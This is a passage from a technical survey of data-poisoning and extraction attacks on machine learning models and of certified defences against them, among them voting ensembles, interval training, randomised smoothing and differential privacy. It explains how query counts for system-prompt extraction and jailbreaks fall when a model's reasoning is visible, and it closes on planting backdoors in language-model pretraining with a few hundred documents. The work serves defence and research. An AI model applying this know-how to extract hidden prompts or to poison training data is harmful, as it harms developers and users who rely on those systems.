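Another limit on attackers is the number of queries they need. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) use mutual information to measure what a language model's replies reveal. Mutual information is the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a reply that settles a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers provides one bit.

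Suppose an attacker wants to identify one of $K$ equally likely secrets with a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$, and each reply provides at most $I$ bits about the secret. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the number of queries must be at least

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I}.$$

If a hidden system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) is one of $2^{100}$ possibilities and each reply leaks two bits, an attacker needs at least 45 queries to succeed 90% of the time. Unlimited computing power doesn't lower this minimum, because computation can't extract information that the replies don't contain.

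Kaneko and Baldwin mostly use a simpler formula, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$, which they say holds for any kind of target. It fails for yes-or-no targets, where one query is enough if the reply reveals the answer, but the formula would require seven at $\varepsilon = 1\%$. At that error rate, the formula follows from Fano's inequality when there are more than about 210 equally likely secrets, so it can apply to hidden prompts. It doesn't give a proved minimum number of queries for jailbreaks, which aim to make a model produce harmful answers, because the paper treats their target as a yes-or-no variable.

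#### Measured query counts

They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 with three kinds of attack: extracting system prompts, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model was supposed to have forgotten. The number of queries needed depended heavily on what the attacker could see:

| Visible output | Approximate queries needed |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 1,000 |
| Answer and the model's scores for possible next tokens | 100 |
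| Answer and full reasoning | A few dozen |

For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, doubling the estimated information per reply roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that didn't adapt needed far more queries and showed no such pattern. Making the model's output less random reduced the information leaked per reply and raised the number of queries needed.

These results complicate the case for longer reasoning as a defence, because showing the reasoning to users can help attackers. Gluch and colleagues cite a similar finding by Wu and colleagues, that extra reasoning makes a model more robust when the reasoning is hidden but can make it less robust when attackers see it.

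The measured counts are not guaranteed minimums, because better attacks might need fewer queries. The experiments also stopped each attack at 2,000 queries. The calculated minimums assume that replies are independent and identically distributed, although an adaptive attacker's queries change over time. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the information in each reply with three methods designed to give lower bounds, and used the largest result. They call this estimate conservative, but it can make a model look safer than it is. If the replies leak more than the estimate, the true minimum number of queries is lower than the calculated one.

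## Certificates from votes among models and from bounded training steps

A certificate against data poisoning guarantees that a prediction can withstand up to a stated number of poisoned training examples. A defender can obtain one by splitting the data among many models and taking a vote, or by training a single model while tracking all the weights an attacker could have caused.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

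Hanneke and colleagues used a majority vote to prove that learning under targeted poisoning is possible. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used a similar vote as a defence for neural networks:

1. Assign each training example to one of $k$ groups by a fixed rule. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by $k$.
2. Train one model on each group.
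3. Run all the models on each new input and return the most common answer.

The rule that assigns an example to a group has to depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples in order of arrival, inserting one at the front would move all the others to different groups. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each group's examples and fix its random seed. One inserted example then changes one model, and so at most one vote.

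Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up shortens the lead by two, so a lead of $g$ votes withstands any number of insertions below $g/2$. Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16 that a message is spam. Eight insertions can at worst reduce this to 26 to 24, so "spam" still wins. A ninth can produce a 25 to 25 tie, and the tie-breaking rule then decides the outcome. Deleting an example also affects only one group. Altering one counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different group, so the same lead withstands only four alterations.

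This proof holds for any data distribution and however much computing power the attacker has. The defender doesn't need a clean dataset either. If an attacker has already inserted up to eight examples, removing them would give the clean data, and the vote trained on that data would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the vote also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data.

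The certificate can't exceed half the number of models, even if they all agree. To withstand the 101 dictionary messages that crippled SpamBayes, a defender would need at least 203 groups, each with about 50 of the 10,000 honest messages.

#### From 2020 to run-off elections

Levine and Feizi's results varied greatly with the difficulty of the task. They split MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, into 3,000 groups of about 20 images. A typical model got half of the test digits right, but the vote got 93% right. The vote classified at least half of the test images correctly with a certificate against 509 insertions or deletions.

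On CIFAR-10, with 50 groups of about 1,000 images, the vote was right 70% of the time and the corresponding budget was only nine. With 250 groups, accuracy fell to 56% and the budget to five. Ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 images get more than 90% right.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) puts each training example in several overlapping groups. The method might, for instance, train 800 models instead of 50, each still on about a fiftieth of the data. A poisoned example then reaches 16 models, the same share as before. But the rule for assigning examples to groups fixes which 16 models it reaches, and the attacker gains nothing from changing any that already vote for the runner-up, as some may.

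*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for other classes by holding a second round between the top two classes, in which each model votes for whichever it scored higher. Suppose 50 models cast 20 votes for "cat", 16 for "dog", 8 for "deer" and 6 for "frog". On these votes alone, the lead of four withstands only one insertion. If 11 of the 14 "deer" and "frog" models scored "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the second round by 31 to 19, and the attacker needs six insertions to force a tie. The attacker could also try to eliminate "cat" in the first round or get a stronger rival into the second, so the certificate uses the route that needs the fewest insertions.

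The second round requires no extra training. With 250 groups on CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for finite aggregation with 16 times as many models. Rezaei and colleagues also tried training several models on each group with different random seeds and averaging their scores. With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Models trained | Up to 5 changes | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
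|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite aggregation | 800 | 60.6% | 48.9% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| 16 models per group with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| 32 models per group with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The last row is surprisingly good. On a traffic-sign dataset, the same increase from 16 to 32 models per group improved certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the jump on CIFAR-10 needs confirmation. Even if it is confirmed, 20 changes are only 0.04% of the training set.

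The next section covers bagging, which draws the groups at random and gives probabilistic certificates. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), covered in a later section, applies voting to language models.

### When the attacker can only change labels

If only the labels may be wrong, the defender can learn features from all the images and split only the labels into groups. Levine and Feizi did this with 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy was 89%, and at least half of the test images had a certificate for 392 changed labels.

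These certificates assume that a single changed label is enough to change a model's vote, which is much too pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each vote can withstand, then find the fewest changed labels that could overturn the result. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. The attacker has to change three votes to force a tie, so the usual certificate covers two changed labels. If it takes 40 changed labels to change each vote, their certificate covers 119.

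To do this calculation exactly, they use a theoretical result that infinitely wide networks behave like kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. With strong enough regularisation, which limits the influence of individual examples, the answer to a two-class question is the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i Q_i,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label of training example $i$, and $Q_i$ measures how similar that example is to the input. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning side, starting with the largest. If the sum is 100 and the largest contributions are 4 each, every flip lowers it by 8, so the answer changes on the thirteenth flip.

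Using more groups sometimes made the certificates worse. With one kind of kernel method on CIFAR-10, the median certificate for correctly classified images was 219 changed labels with 10 groups and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 groups and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 had some certificates for up to 1,000 changed labels, whereas a vote among 1,000 models under the usual assumption can't certify more than 500. But the median of 219 is lower than Levine and Feizi's 2020 median of 392, so the choice of model also matters a lot.

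The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the error for a finite network shrinks as its width grows. The network used for CIFAR-10 also had no non-linear activation, so it was equivalent to a linear classifier on features learned beforehand.

Splitting works badly when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the smaller datasets supported only about ten groups, and the vote had almost no certified accuracy against even one change.

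### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. For a particular input, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the label with, say, 90% reliability. They conjectured that an attacker who inserts or removes on the order of $N/n$ examples in a training set of size $N$ can reduce any learner to guessing that input's label. If recognising a certain photograph takes at least 1,000 clean images, a training set of 50,000 could withstand at most some fixed multiple of 50 changes.

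If this is true, partitioning is nearly optimal. A defender can divide the 50,000 images into 50 groups of 1,000, so that each model has enough data to usually be right. The correct answer then leads by a fixed share of the 50 votes, and the certificate is also of order $N/n$. The defence needs a learner that uses limited data as well as possible, so a better learner should improve the certificates. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on automatically altered copies of the images. For similar certified accuracy, the budget roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

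#### What has a proof

Wang and colleagues analysed three kinds of task, considering only learners that genuinely depend on the training data:

- The inputs fall into $k$ groups that the learner can already tell apart, and it only has to learn their names. This takes on the order of $k$ clean examples, and poisoning a fraction of order $1/k$ defeats any learner.
- There are $m$ unrelated inputs whose labels the learner has to memorise. With $m = 1{,}000$ equally common inputs, about 2,300 random examples are enough to include a given input with 90% probability. In a training set of 50,000, that input appears about 50 times, and an attacker who deletes those copies leaves the learner guessing.
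- Each of $k$ classes follows a Gaussian distribution around an unknown centre. Here the proof shows that learning takes at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ examples, and that poisoning a fraction of order $\Delta/k$ is enough. $\Delta$ is a total variation distance that measures how much closer the input is to the right centre than to the next one.

They support the general conjecture with the same two-worlds argument that Kearns and Li used. If the total variation distance between the two worlds is $\delta$, a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can hide the difference by changing a fraction $\delta$ of the data on average. This suggests the $N/n$ rule but doesn't prove it, because a learner may need many more than $1/\delta$ examples.

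The rule seems to fail when honest labels disagree. Suppose 55% of people consider a newsletter to be spam. The majority of about 160 honest labels is right 90% of the time, so with a million labels $N/n$ is about 6,000. But the million labels would split roughly 550,000 to 450,000, so an attacker would have to insert about 100,000 labels to reverse the majority. If only 50.5% of people consider it spam, $N/n$ falls to about 60, while the attacker still needs about 10,000 insertions. The ratio of insertions needed to $N/n$ grows without limit as opinion becomes more evenly divided, so no fixed multiple of $N/n$ is always enough to reverse the majority. In this case, one majority over all the labels is also far more robust than a vote among small groups, which fits Mohgaonkar and colleagues' finding that splitting can waste the robustness of a good model.

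The conjecture concerns one target at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate how much an attack can reduce overall accuracy, because one set of poisoned examples may not be able to affect every test input.

### Following every possible training run

Voting requires a defender to replace one model with many. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead train one model and calculate how far poisoned data could have moved its weights. The method records an interval for each weight that contains every value an attacker could cause:

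1. Start from fixed initial weights, so that each interval has zero width.
2. For each training example, calculate the smallest and largest gradient that any weights within the current intervals could produce.
3. Allow for the worst changes that the attacker could make to $m$ examples in the batch, and widen the range of the average gradient accordingly.
4. Apply the training step to the intervals, and repeat.
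5. After training, calculate the range of scores that the final intervals allow for each class. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, the prediction has a certificate.

An attacker who can replace examples with anything could insert one with an enormous gradient. The defender therefore clips each component of every gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so $m$ new examples can add at most $m\kappa$ to each component of the sum in either direction. The certificate also assumes that the initial weights, data order and training settings are fixed.

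#### Why the intervals widen

The intervals contain many combinations of weights that no attack could produce. For each weight, the method assumes that the attacker poisons whichever examples affect that weight most, although a real attacker must choose one set of examples for all the weights. The method also lets the attacker use the full budget in every batch.

Intervals also don't record how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a weight $w$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient is $w$, and each training step subtracts a tenth of the gradient. The true result is $0.9w$, which lies between 0.81 and 0.99, so the width of the range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.18. Interval arithmetic treats $w$ and its gradient as if they could vary separately. It combines the smallest weight with the largest gradient, and vice versa, to get a range from 0.79 to 1.01. After 100 such steps, the true range would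 be about 0.000005 wide, but the calculated one would be more than 2,700 wide, even without any further poisoning.

Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data. The bounds were also looser for problems with more than two classes.

#### Sizes, budgets and running times

The interval calculations usually make training take less than twice as long. On MNIST, with each image reduced to 32 numbers, the calculations took a few seconds, but a vote among 3,000 models gave stronger certificates against changed labels in every case tested. Sosnin and colleagues say training those models takes about 20 hours, although the times Levine and Feizi reported for their label-only method add up to about 8.

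The larger tests involved fine-tuning only the last layers of a network. One used a small image network to distinguish normal from abnormal eye scans, in batches of 6,000, half of which might be poisoned. Certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch. Another test used a network that predicts steering angles for a self-driving car, and the attacker could slightly change the labels of 300 examples.

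More precise bounds are possible but take longer to compute. For a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, Sosnin and colleagues calculated how far one changed label could move the weights. Interval arithmetic took about 2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 340. Representing the whole training run as a single optimisation problem reduced the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

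### Exact certificates by mixed-integer programming

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) apply this optimisation approach directly to the attacker's goal. They write the choice of poisoned examples, every training step and the final test as one set of equations. Some variables, such as whether the attacker changes a given example, can only be 0 or 1. A standard solver then searches for the worst possible attack.

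During the search, the solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the upper limit, the certificate is exact and the defender also has the attack that achieves it. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

The tests used linear models with at most 10 input features and 320 training examples. On 100 points from two crescent-shaped classes, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six labels out of 100. Interval methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in these experiments, partly because the datasets were small.

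### Comparing the two approaches

Voting reaches larger systems, but at a much higher cost in ordinary accuracy when the attacker can change the images as well as the labels:

| | Voting | Intervals | Exact programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 50 to 3,000 in the original tests | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on ordinary accuracy | 70% on CIFAR-10 with 50 groups, 45% with 1,000 | Some loss from clipping or shorter training | None, as training is unchanged |
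| Largest systems in these tests | Networks trained from scratch on 50,000 to 60,000 images | Last layers of small image networks | Linear models with about ten weights |

A developer could in principle use voting with any model, but would have to train and run it dozens or hundreds of times. Certifying a single model avoids this repetition, but so far it has worked only for small systems or limited fine-tuning.

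Mohgaonkar and colleagues combined the methods by using interval bounds to calculate how many changed labels each network in a vote could withstand. This gave stronger certificates than the usual vote count when there were a small or moderate number of groups. The advantage disappeared with many groups, because each network had so few labels that changing one could often change its vote.

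## Certificates from random noise and differential privacy

A defender can also obtain certificates by adding random noise to the training data. If the noise makes a clean dataset and a poisoned one hard to tell apart, a model trained on the noisy data can't depend much on which one the defender started with. Suppose the distributions of the two noisy datasets have a total variation distance of 0.1. By the data-processing inequality, training a model on the noisy data and using it to classify a message can't increase this distance. So if the model labels the message as spam in 80% of runs on the clean data, it does so in at least 70% of runs on the poisoned data.

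Any single run could still go wrong, so in randomised smoothing the defender repeats the noise and the training many times and returns the most common answer. If the distance is $\tau$, the attacker can lower the winning answer's share of the votes and raise the runner-up's by at most $\tau$ each, so the result stays the same whenever the lead is more than $2\tau$. This holds for any learning method, however much computing power the attacker has. As with votes among models trained on separate groups of examples, the defender doesn't need the clean data.

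### From noisy inputs to noisy labels

Researchers first used smoothing against adversarial examples, with an ordinary trained model and noise only on the input. Suppose a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs answers "cat" for 90% of noisy copies of a picture, where each pixel value has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.5 units of Euclidean distance, the total variation distance between the two distributions of noisy copies is 0.38, so "cat" still gets at least 52% of the votes.

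That calculation is too pessimistic. Total variation distance measures the largest change in any event's probability, but the event that matters here is a wrong answer, which has a 10% probability before the attack. The attack can raise that to at most 39%, not 48%. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues derived the exact limit for Gaussian noise. It certifies this picture against changes of up to 0.64 units, compared with 0.52 using total variation alone.

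Adding noise to the target input can't protect a model that poisoning has made wrong everywhere near that input, so the defender has to use noise to randomise training as well.

*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes how to do this when the attacker changes labels. The defender trains many classifiers, each on a copy of the data with some labels flipped at random. Suppose there are two classes and each label flips with probability 40%. If the attacker has changed ten labels, the total variation distance is 0.47, however large the dataset is. The winning class then needs about 97% of the votes for the prediction to be certified. With thousands of examples, a learner may still reach that share, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones three to two.

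### Random training sets

Bagging randomises which examples each model sees. The defender draws $k$ examples from a training set of $n$, with replacement, trains a model on them and repeats. If the attacker has altered $m$ examples, a bag contains none of them with probability $(1-m/n)^k$. The total variation distance is therefore at most

$$1-\left(1-\frac mn\right)^k.$$

If 300 of the 60,000 images in MNIST are poisoned, a bag of 100 has a 0.39 probability of containing at least one of them. To certify a prediction, the winning class must then lead by 79% of the vote. Even a unanimous vote can't be certified against more than 414 poisoned images, since the required lead would exceed 100%. Smaller bags raise that limit but produce less accurate models.

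The certificate for bagging assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model, even if the attacker barely changed that example. RAB, a defence by Weber and colleagues, instead adds Gaussian noise to every training image and to the test image. Its certificate covers attacks up to a limit on the combined size of all the changes. If the attacker changes 300 images by 1 unit each, the combined size is $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17. Reducing the total variation distance to 0.28 would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 24, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

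BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, combines the two ideas for discrete data. It draws a bag, then replaces some of the pixel values and labels at random. The four methods protect against different attackers:

| Method | Noise | Limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Random changes to labels | Number of labels changed |
| Bagging | Random choice of examples | Number of examples altered |
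| RAB | Gaussian noise on all images | Combined size of the changes |
| BagFlip | Random choice of examples, then random replacement of values | Number of examples altered, and number of values changed in each |

BagFlip limits how many pixels the attacker changes, so it gains nothing over bagging against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly.

### One calculation for many kinds of noise

Each of these methods originally needed its own proof. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a general method for deriving certificates. They describe the attacker with four limits:

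- how many training examples the attacker alters,
- how far the attacker can move the features of each one,
- whether the attacker can change its label, and
- how far the attacker can move the test input.

The attacker can replace examples but can't insert or delete them. The defender draws a bag and adds noise to the features, and possibly the labels, of each example in it. If the test input may contain a trigger, the defender adds noise to that too, then trains a model and records its answer. The defender can leave out any of these kinds of noise, so the framework includes the earlier methods as special cases.

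The difficult part is measuring how far apart the clean and poisoned versions of this process are. An f-divergence compares two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ through the ratio of the probabilities that they give to each outcome:

$$D_f(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_\nu\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\nu}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=|u-1|/2$ gives total variation distance. The data-processing inequality holds for every f-divergence.

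There are about $10^{478}$ ways to draw 100 images from 60,000 in order, so nobody can compare the two distributions outcome by outcome. Rose and Oprea pair each clean bag with the poisoned bag that has the same positions in the dataset. They prove that the overall divergence is at most the average of the divergences between paired bags. Intuitively, the average measures how well a tester could tell the two cases apart if they also knew which positions were drawn, and extra information can't make that harder. The divergence between paired bags depends only on the number of poisoned examples in the poisoned bag, so the $10^{478}$ pairs fall into 101 groups.

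#### 300 altered digits

Suppose the attacker alters 300 of the 60,000 MNIST images, leaving the labels and the test image alone, and can move each altered image by 1 unit, enough to turn one black pixel white or to change all 784 pixels by about 0.036. The defender uses bags of 100 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a bag contains $s$ poisoned images, the change to the bag has size $\sqrt s$, and the total variation distance is $2\Phi(\sqrt s)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve.

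| Poisoned images in the bag | Share of bags | Distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.4% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 0.92 or more | 0.01 |

The total is about 0.28, so the winning class must lead by about 0.57, compared with 0.79 for bagging alone. The noise lowers the required lead by partly hiding the poison in the bags that contain it. If the attacker can move each image by 2 units, the total rises to 0.38 and the noise hardly helps.

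In the last step, the defender solves an optimisation problem to find the worst vote shares that the divergence limits allow. Suppose 70% of the models answer "3", 10% answer "8" and 20% give other answers. Under the total variation limit, an attacker could reduce "3" to about 42% and raise "8" to about 38%. "3" would still win, so the prediction has a certificate. With the bound for bagging alone, "8" could win by 49% to 31%.

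#### Other divergences

The defender can add limits from other f-divergences, which leave the attacker fewer possibilities and so can give tighter certificates. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach for attacks on inputs. The most useful family is the hockey-stick divergences. For $\beta \ge 1$, the hockey-stick divergence is the largest amount by which any event's probability on the poisoned data exceeds $\beta$ times its probability on the clean data. With $\beta = 1$ it equals total variation distance. Using exact values for every $\beta$ gives the best certificate possible from the vote shares alone.

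In the example with 300 altered digits, total variation is the best choice unless the runner-up gets fewer than about 5% of the votes. The other divergences matter more for backdoors. If the attacker can also move the test image by 1 unit, the total variation bound rises to 0.75, which is too high to certify anything, but the hockey-stick bound for $\beta = 15$ is 0.37. In a task with two classes, if the models are wrong 0.8% of the time on clean data, they are wrong at most $15\times0.8\%+37\%$, or 49%, of the time on poisoned data, so the majority is still right. However, models trained on 100 noisy images are unlikely to vote so nearly unanimously on clean data.

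### Results on digits and photographs

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each experiment on MNIST and 1,000 for each on CIFAR-10. The certificates are probabilistic, because the defender has to estimate the true vote shares from a finite number of models. Rose and Oprea allow a 0.1% chance that at least one estimate across the whole test set is wrong. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, each estimate can have only a one in 100 million chance of being wrong. Even if all 1,000 models vote for the same class, the defender can then conclude only that its true share is at least about 98%.

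The estimates also require random draws that the attacker can't predict. An attacker who knew which images would go into each bag could concentrate the poison where it would change the most votes. Weak random number generators like those Prabhu and colleagues found in machine-learning software could therefore undermine these certificates.

One backdoor test involved distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images. The attacker could move both the altered training images and the test image by 1 unit. When the attacker altered 2% of the training images, or about 260, certified accuracy was over 45%. This is a large improvement over RAB, which certified nothing when more than 0.5% were altered. However, a model that always answered "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 52% on this test set, since no amount of poison could change its answer.

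Photographs are harder to classify and so need larger bags, which are more likely to contain poison. With bags of 1,000 from the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, bagging can't certify a prediction against more than 34 altered images, even if every model agrees. In a test with bags of 200, plain bagging had a certified accuracy of 14.7% when the attacker could alter 25 of the images (0.05%) and their labels, compared with the 10% that always giving the same answer would score.

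Adding label noise improved on bagging only in tasks with two classes, not for CIFAR-10 or all ten MNIST digits. For 1s and 7s, heavy noise on both images and labels produced some certificates for up to 3.5% of the training set. Rose and Oprea suggest that label noise is so harmful because the label is the learner's only information about what to predict, whereas an image can lose some detail in every pixel and still be recognisable.

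Without an attack, plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with image noise. The best type of noise depended on how the experiments measured the attacker's changes. Gaussian noise was best for Euclidean distance and for a limit on the change to each pixel. When the limit applied to the sum of the changes to all pixels, uniform noise was competitive at moderate levels of poisoning, and Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, was slightly better than Gaussian at poisoning levels of 1.5% or more. Rose and Oprea say they don't yet understand how best to balance smaller bags and stronger noise.

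The framework's bounds may be too cautious, because they assume the learner knows which positions the defender drew. Rose and Oprea show that BagFlip's original proof makes the same assumption. For plain bagging, the assumption makes no difference if all the examples are distinct.

### How differential privacy limits poison

Differential privacy is a way of training on personal data without revealing much about any one person. Since it limits how much one example can affect the result, it also limits poisoning. A training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

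$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

Smoothing has been linked to privacy from the start. Lecuyer and colleagues derived early certificates for noisy inputs from the privacy guarantees of the noise, and Cohen and colleagues later found the exact limits.

The exponential weights that Chornomaz and colleagues used against targeted poisoning are private in this sense. Changing one of $n$ examples changes a model's training error by at most $1/n$, and so the model's weight by a factor of at most $e^{t/n}$. The sum of the weights changes by at most the same factor, so $\varepsilon = 2t/n$. With 100,000 examples and $t = 26$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0005.

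#### From one example to many

The guarantee extends to $m$ poisoned examples because we can treat them as $m$ successive changes to the dataset. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so together they multiply it by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. This property is called group privacy. For the exponential weights above, 100 poisoned examples can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 5%.

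The guarantee weakens exponentially as $m$ grows. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a privately trained spam filter misclassifies the rival's bid in 0.1% of training runs on clean data. Ten poisoned messages can raise this rate to at most 0.27%, and fifty can raise it to at most 15%. With seventy, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer gives any guarantee.

The same reasoning gives a certificate for a vote among privately trained models. If the winner's share is $p_1$ and the runner-up's is $p_2$, the winner stays ahead as long as

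$$m<\frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a vote of 99% to 1%, this certifies 22 poisoned examples. To certify twice as many, the runner-up's share would have to fall to about 0.01%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the 99% to 1% vote certifies only two.

#### Private training of neural networks

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. At each step, it includes each training example in the batch with a small probability, shrinks any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. Its guarantee adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition, because Gaussian noise can't limit the ratio for very rare outcomes.

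Early work on privacy and poisoning bounded the average damage across a test set. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, extended this guarantee to individual predictions. They assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the dataset and the training method, and can add, delete or modify examples. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they reported certificates that hold against more than twice as many poisoned examples as those from earlier methods.

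These figures now look unreliable. To cover $m$ poisoned examples, Liu and colleagues replaced the probability $q$ that a batch contains one particular example with $1-(1-q)^m$, the probability that it contains at least one of $m$. But in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) point out that this analysis doesn't allow for the greater effect of several poisoned examples together. Two in the same batch can shift the total gradient twice as far as one. With 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and an average batch size of 128, about 2.7% of batches would contain two or more, or around 86 batches over eight passes through the data.

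#### Privacy profiles

Saxena and colleagues account for this by treating additions and removals separately. For a budget of $m$ changes, they check all $m+1$ ways of dividing it between the two, and each calculation includes batches with several poisoned examples. They also replace a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. The profile is the set of hockey-stick divergences that Rose and Oprea use, with $\beta = e^\varepsilon$. Software written for privacy research can numerically combine the profiles of thousands of training steps.

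A rough calculation shows what this can certify. In their experiments, the noise was three times the limit on each gradient, and each CIFAR-10 image had a 0.256% chance of being in a batch. Saxena and colleagues observe that a step with these settings behaves much like one that uses every image but has noise of $3/0.00256$, or about 1,170 times the limit. Eight passes take 3,125 steps, so $m$ added or removed images shift the result by about

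$$\frac{m\sqrt{3{,}125}}{1{,}170}\approx 0.048\,m$$

standard deviations. If the winning class gets 90% of the votes, the exact limit for Gaussian noise certifies 26 images out of 50,000. If it gets 99%, the limit is 48. Training for four times as long would halve both numbers.

They report higher certified accuracy than the earlier privacy analysis gives, both in its original form and in their corrected version. However, the defender has to train many private models to estimate the votes, and the noise may reduce accuracy.

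#### Adding a trigger

Privacy profiles can also cover backdoors. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the test input and combines the noise's privacy profile with that of the training procedure. In the rough calculation for CIFAR-10, if the attacker can also move the test image by half a standard deviation of this noise, a 90% vote certifies the prediction against 24 poisoned images instead of 26. This assumes that the vote still reaches 90% on noisy images.

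The same method works for votes among models trained on separate parts of the data, if we think of each vote as the answer of one model chosen at random. With $N$ models, $m$ insertions or deletions affect the chosen model with probability at most $m/N$. If $\delta_{\text{test}}$ is the total variation distance due to the trigger, the combined distance is at most

$$\frac mN+\left(1-\frac mN\right)\delta_{\text{test}}.$$

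With 100 models, ten poisoned examples and a trigger half the size of the noise, this is about 0.28, so the winner needs a lead of 0.56. Without a trigger, a lead of 0.2 is enough. The defender trains the 100 models once and reuses them for every test input, which takes much less compute than training thousands of models on random bags.

Saxena and colleagues started all their models from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Their certificates therefore cover poison in the MNIST or CIFAR-10 images used for further training, but not poison in ImageNet. A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model with differential privacy has the same problem, because the privacy guarantee applies only to the fine-tuning data.

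## Controlled poisoning of large language models

Much of the text used to pretrain language models comes from the web, where anyone can publish. The number of poisoned documents an attacker publishes doesn't grow when developers collect more data. Earlier pretraining experiments nevertheless gave the attacker a fixed fraction of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead tested attacks with a fixed number of poisoned documents.

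### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on about 10 or 40. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

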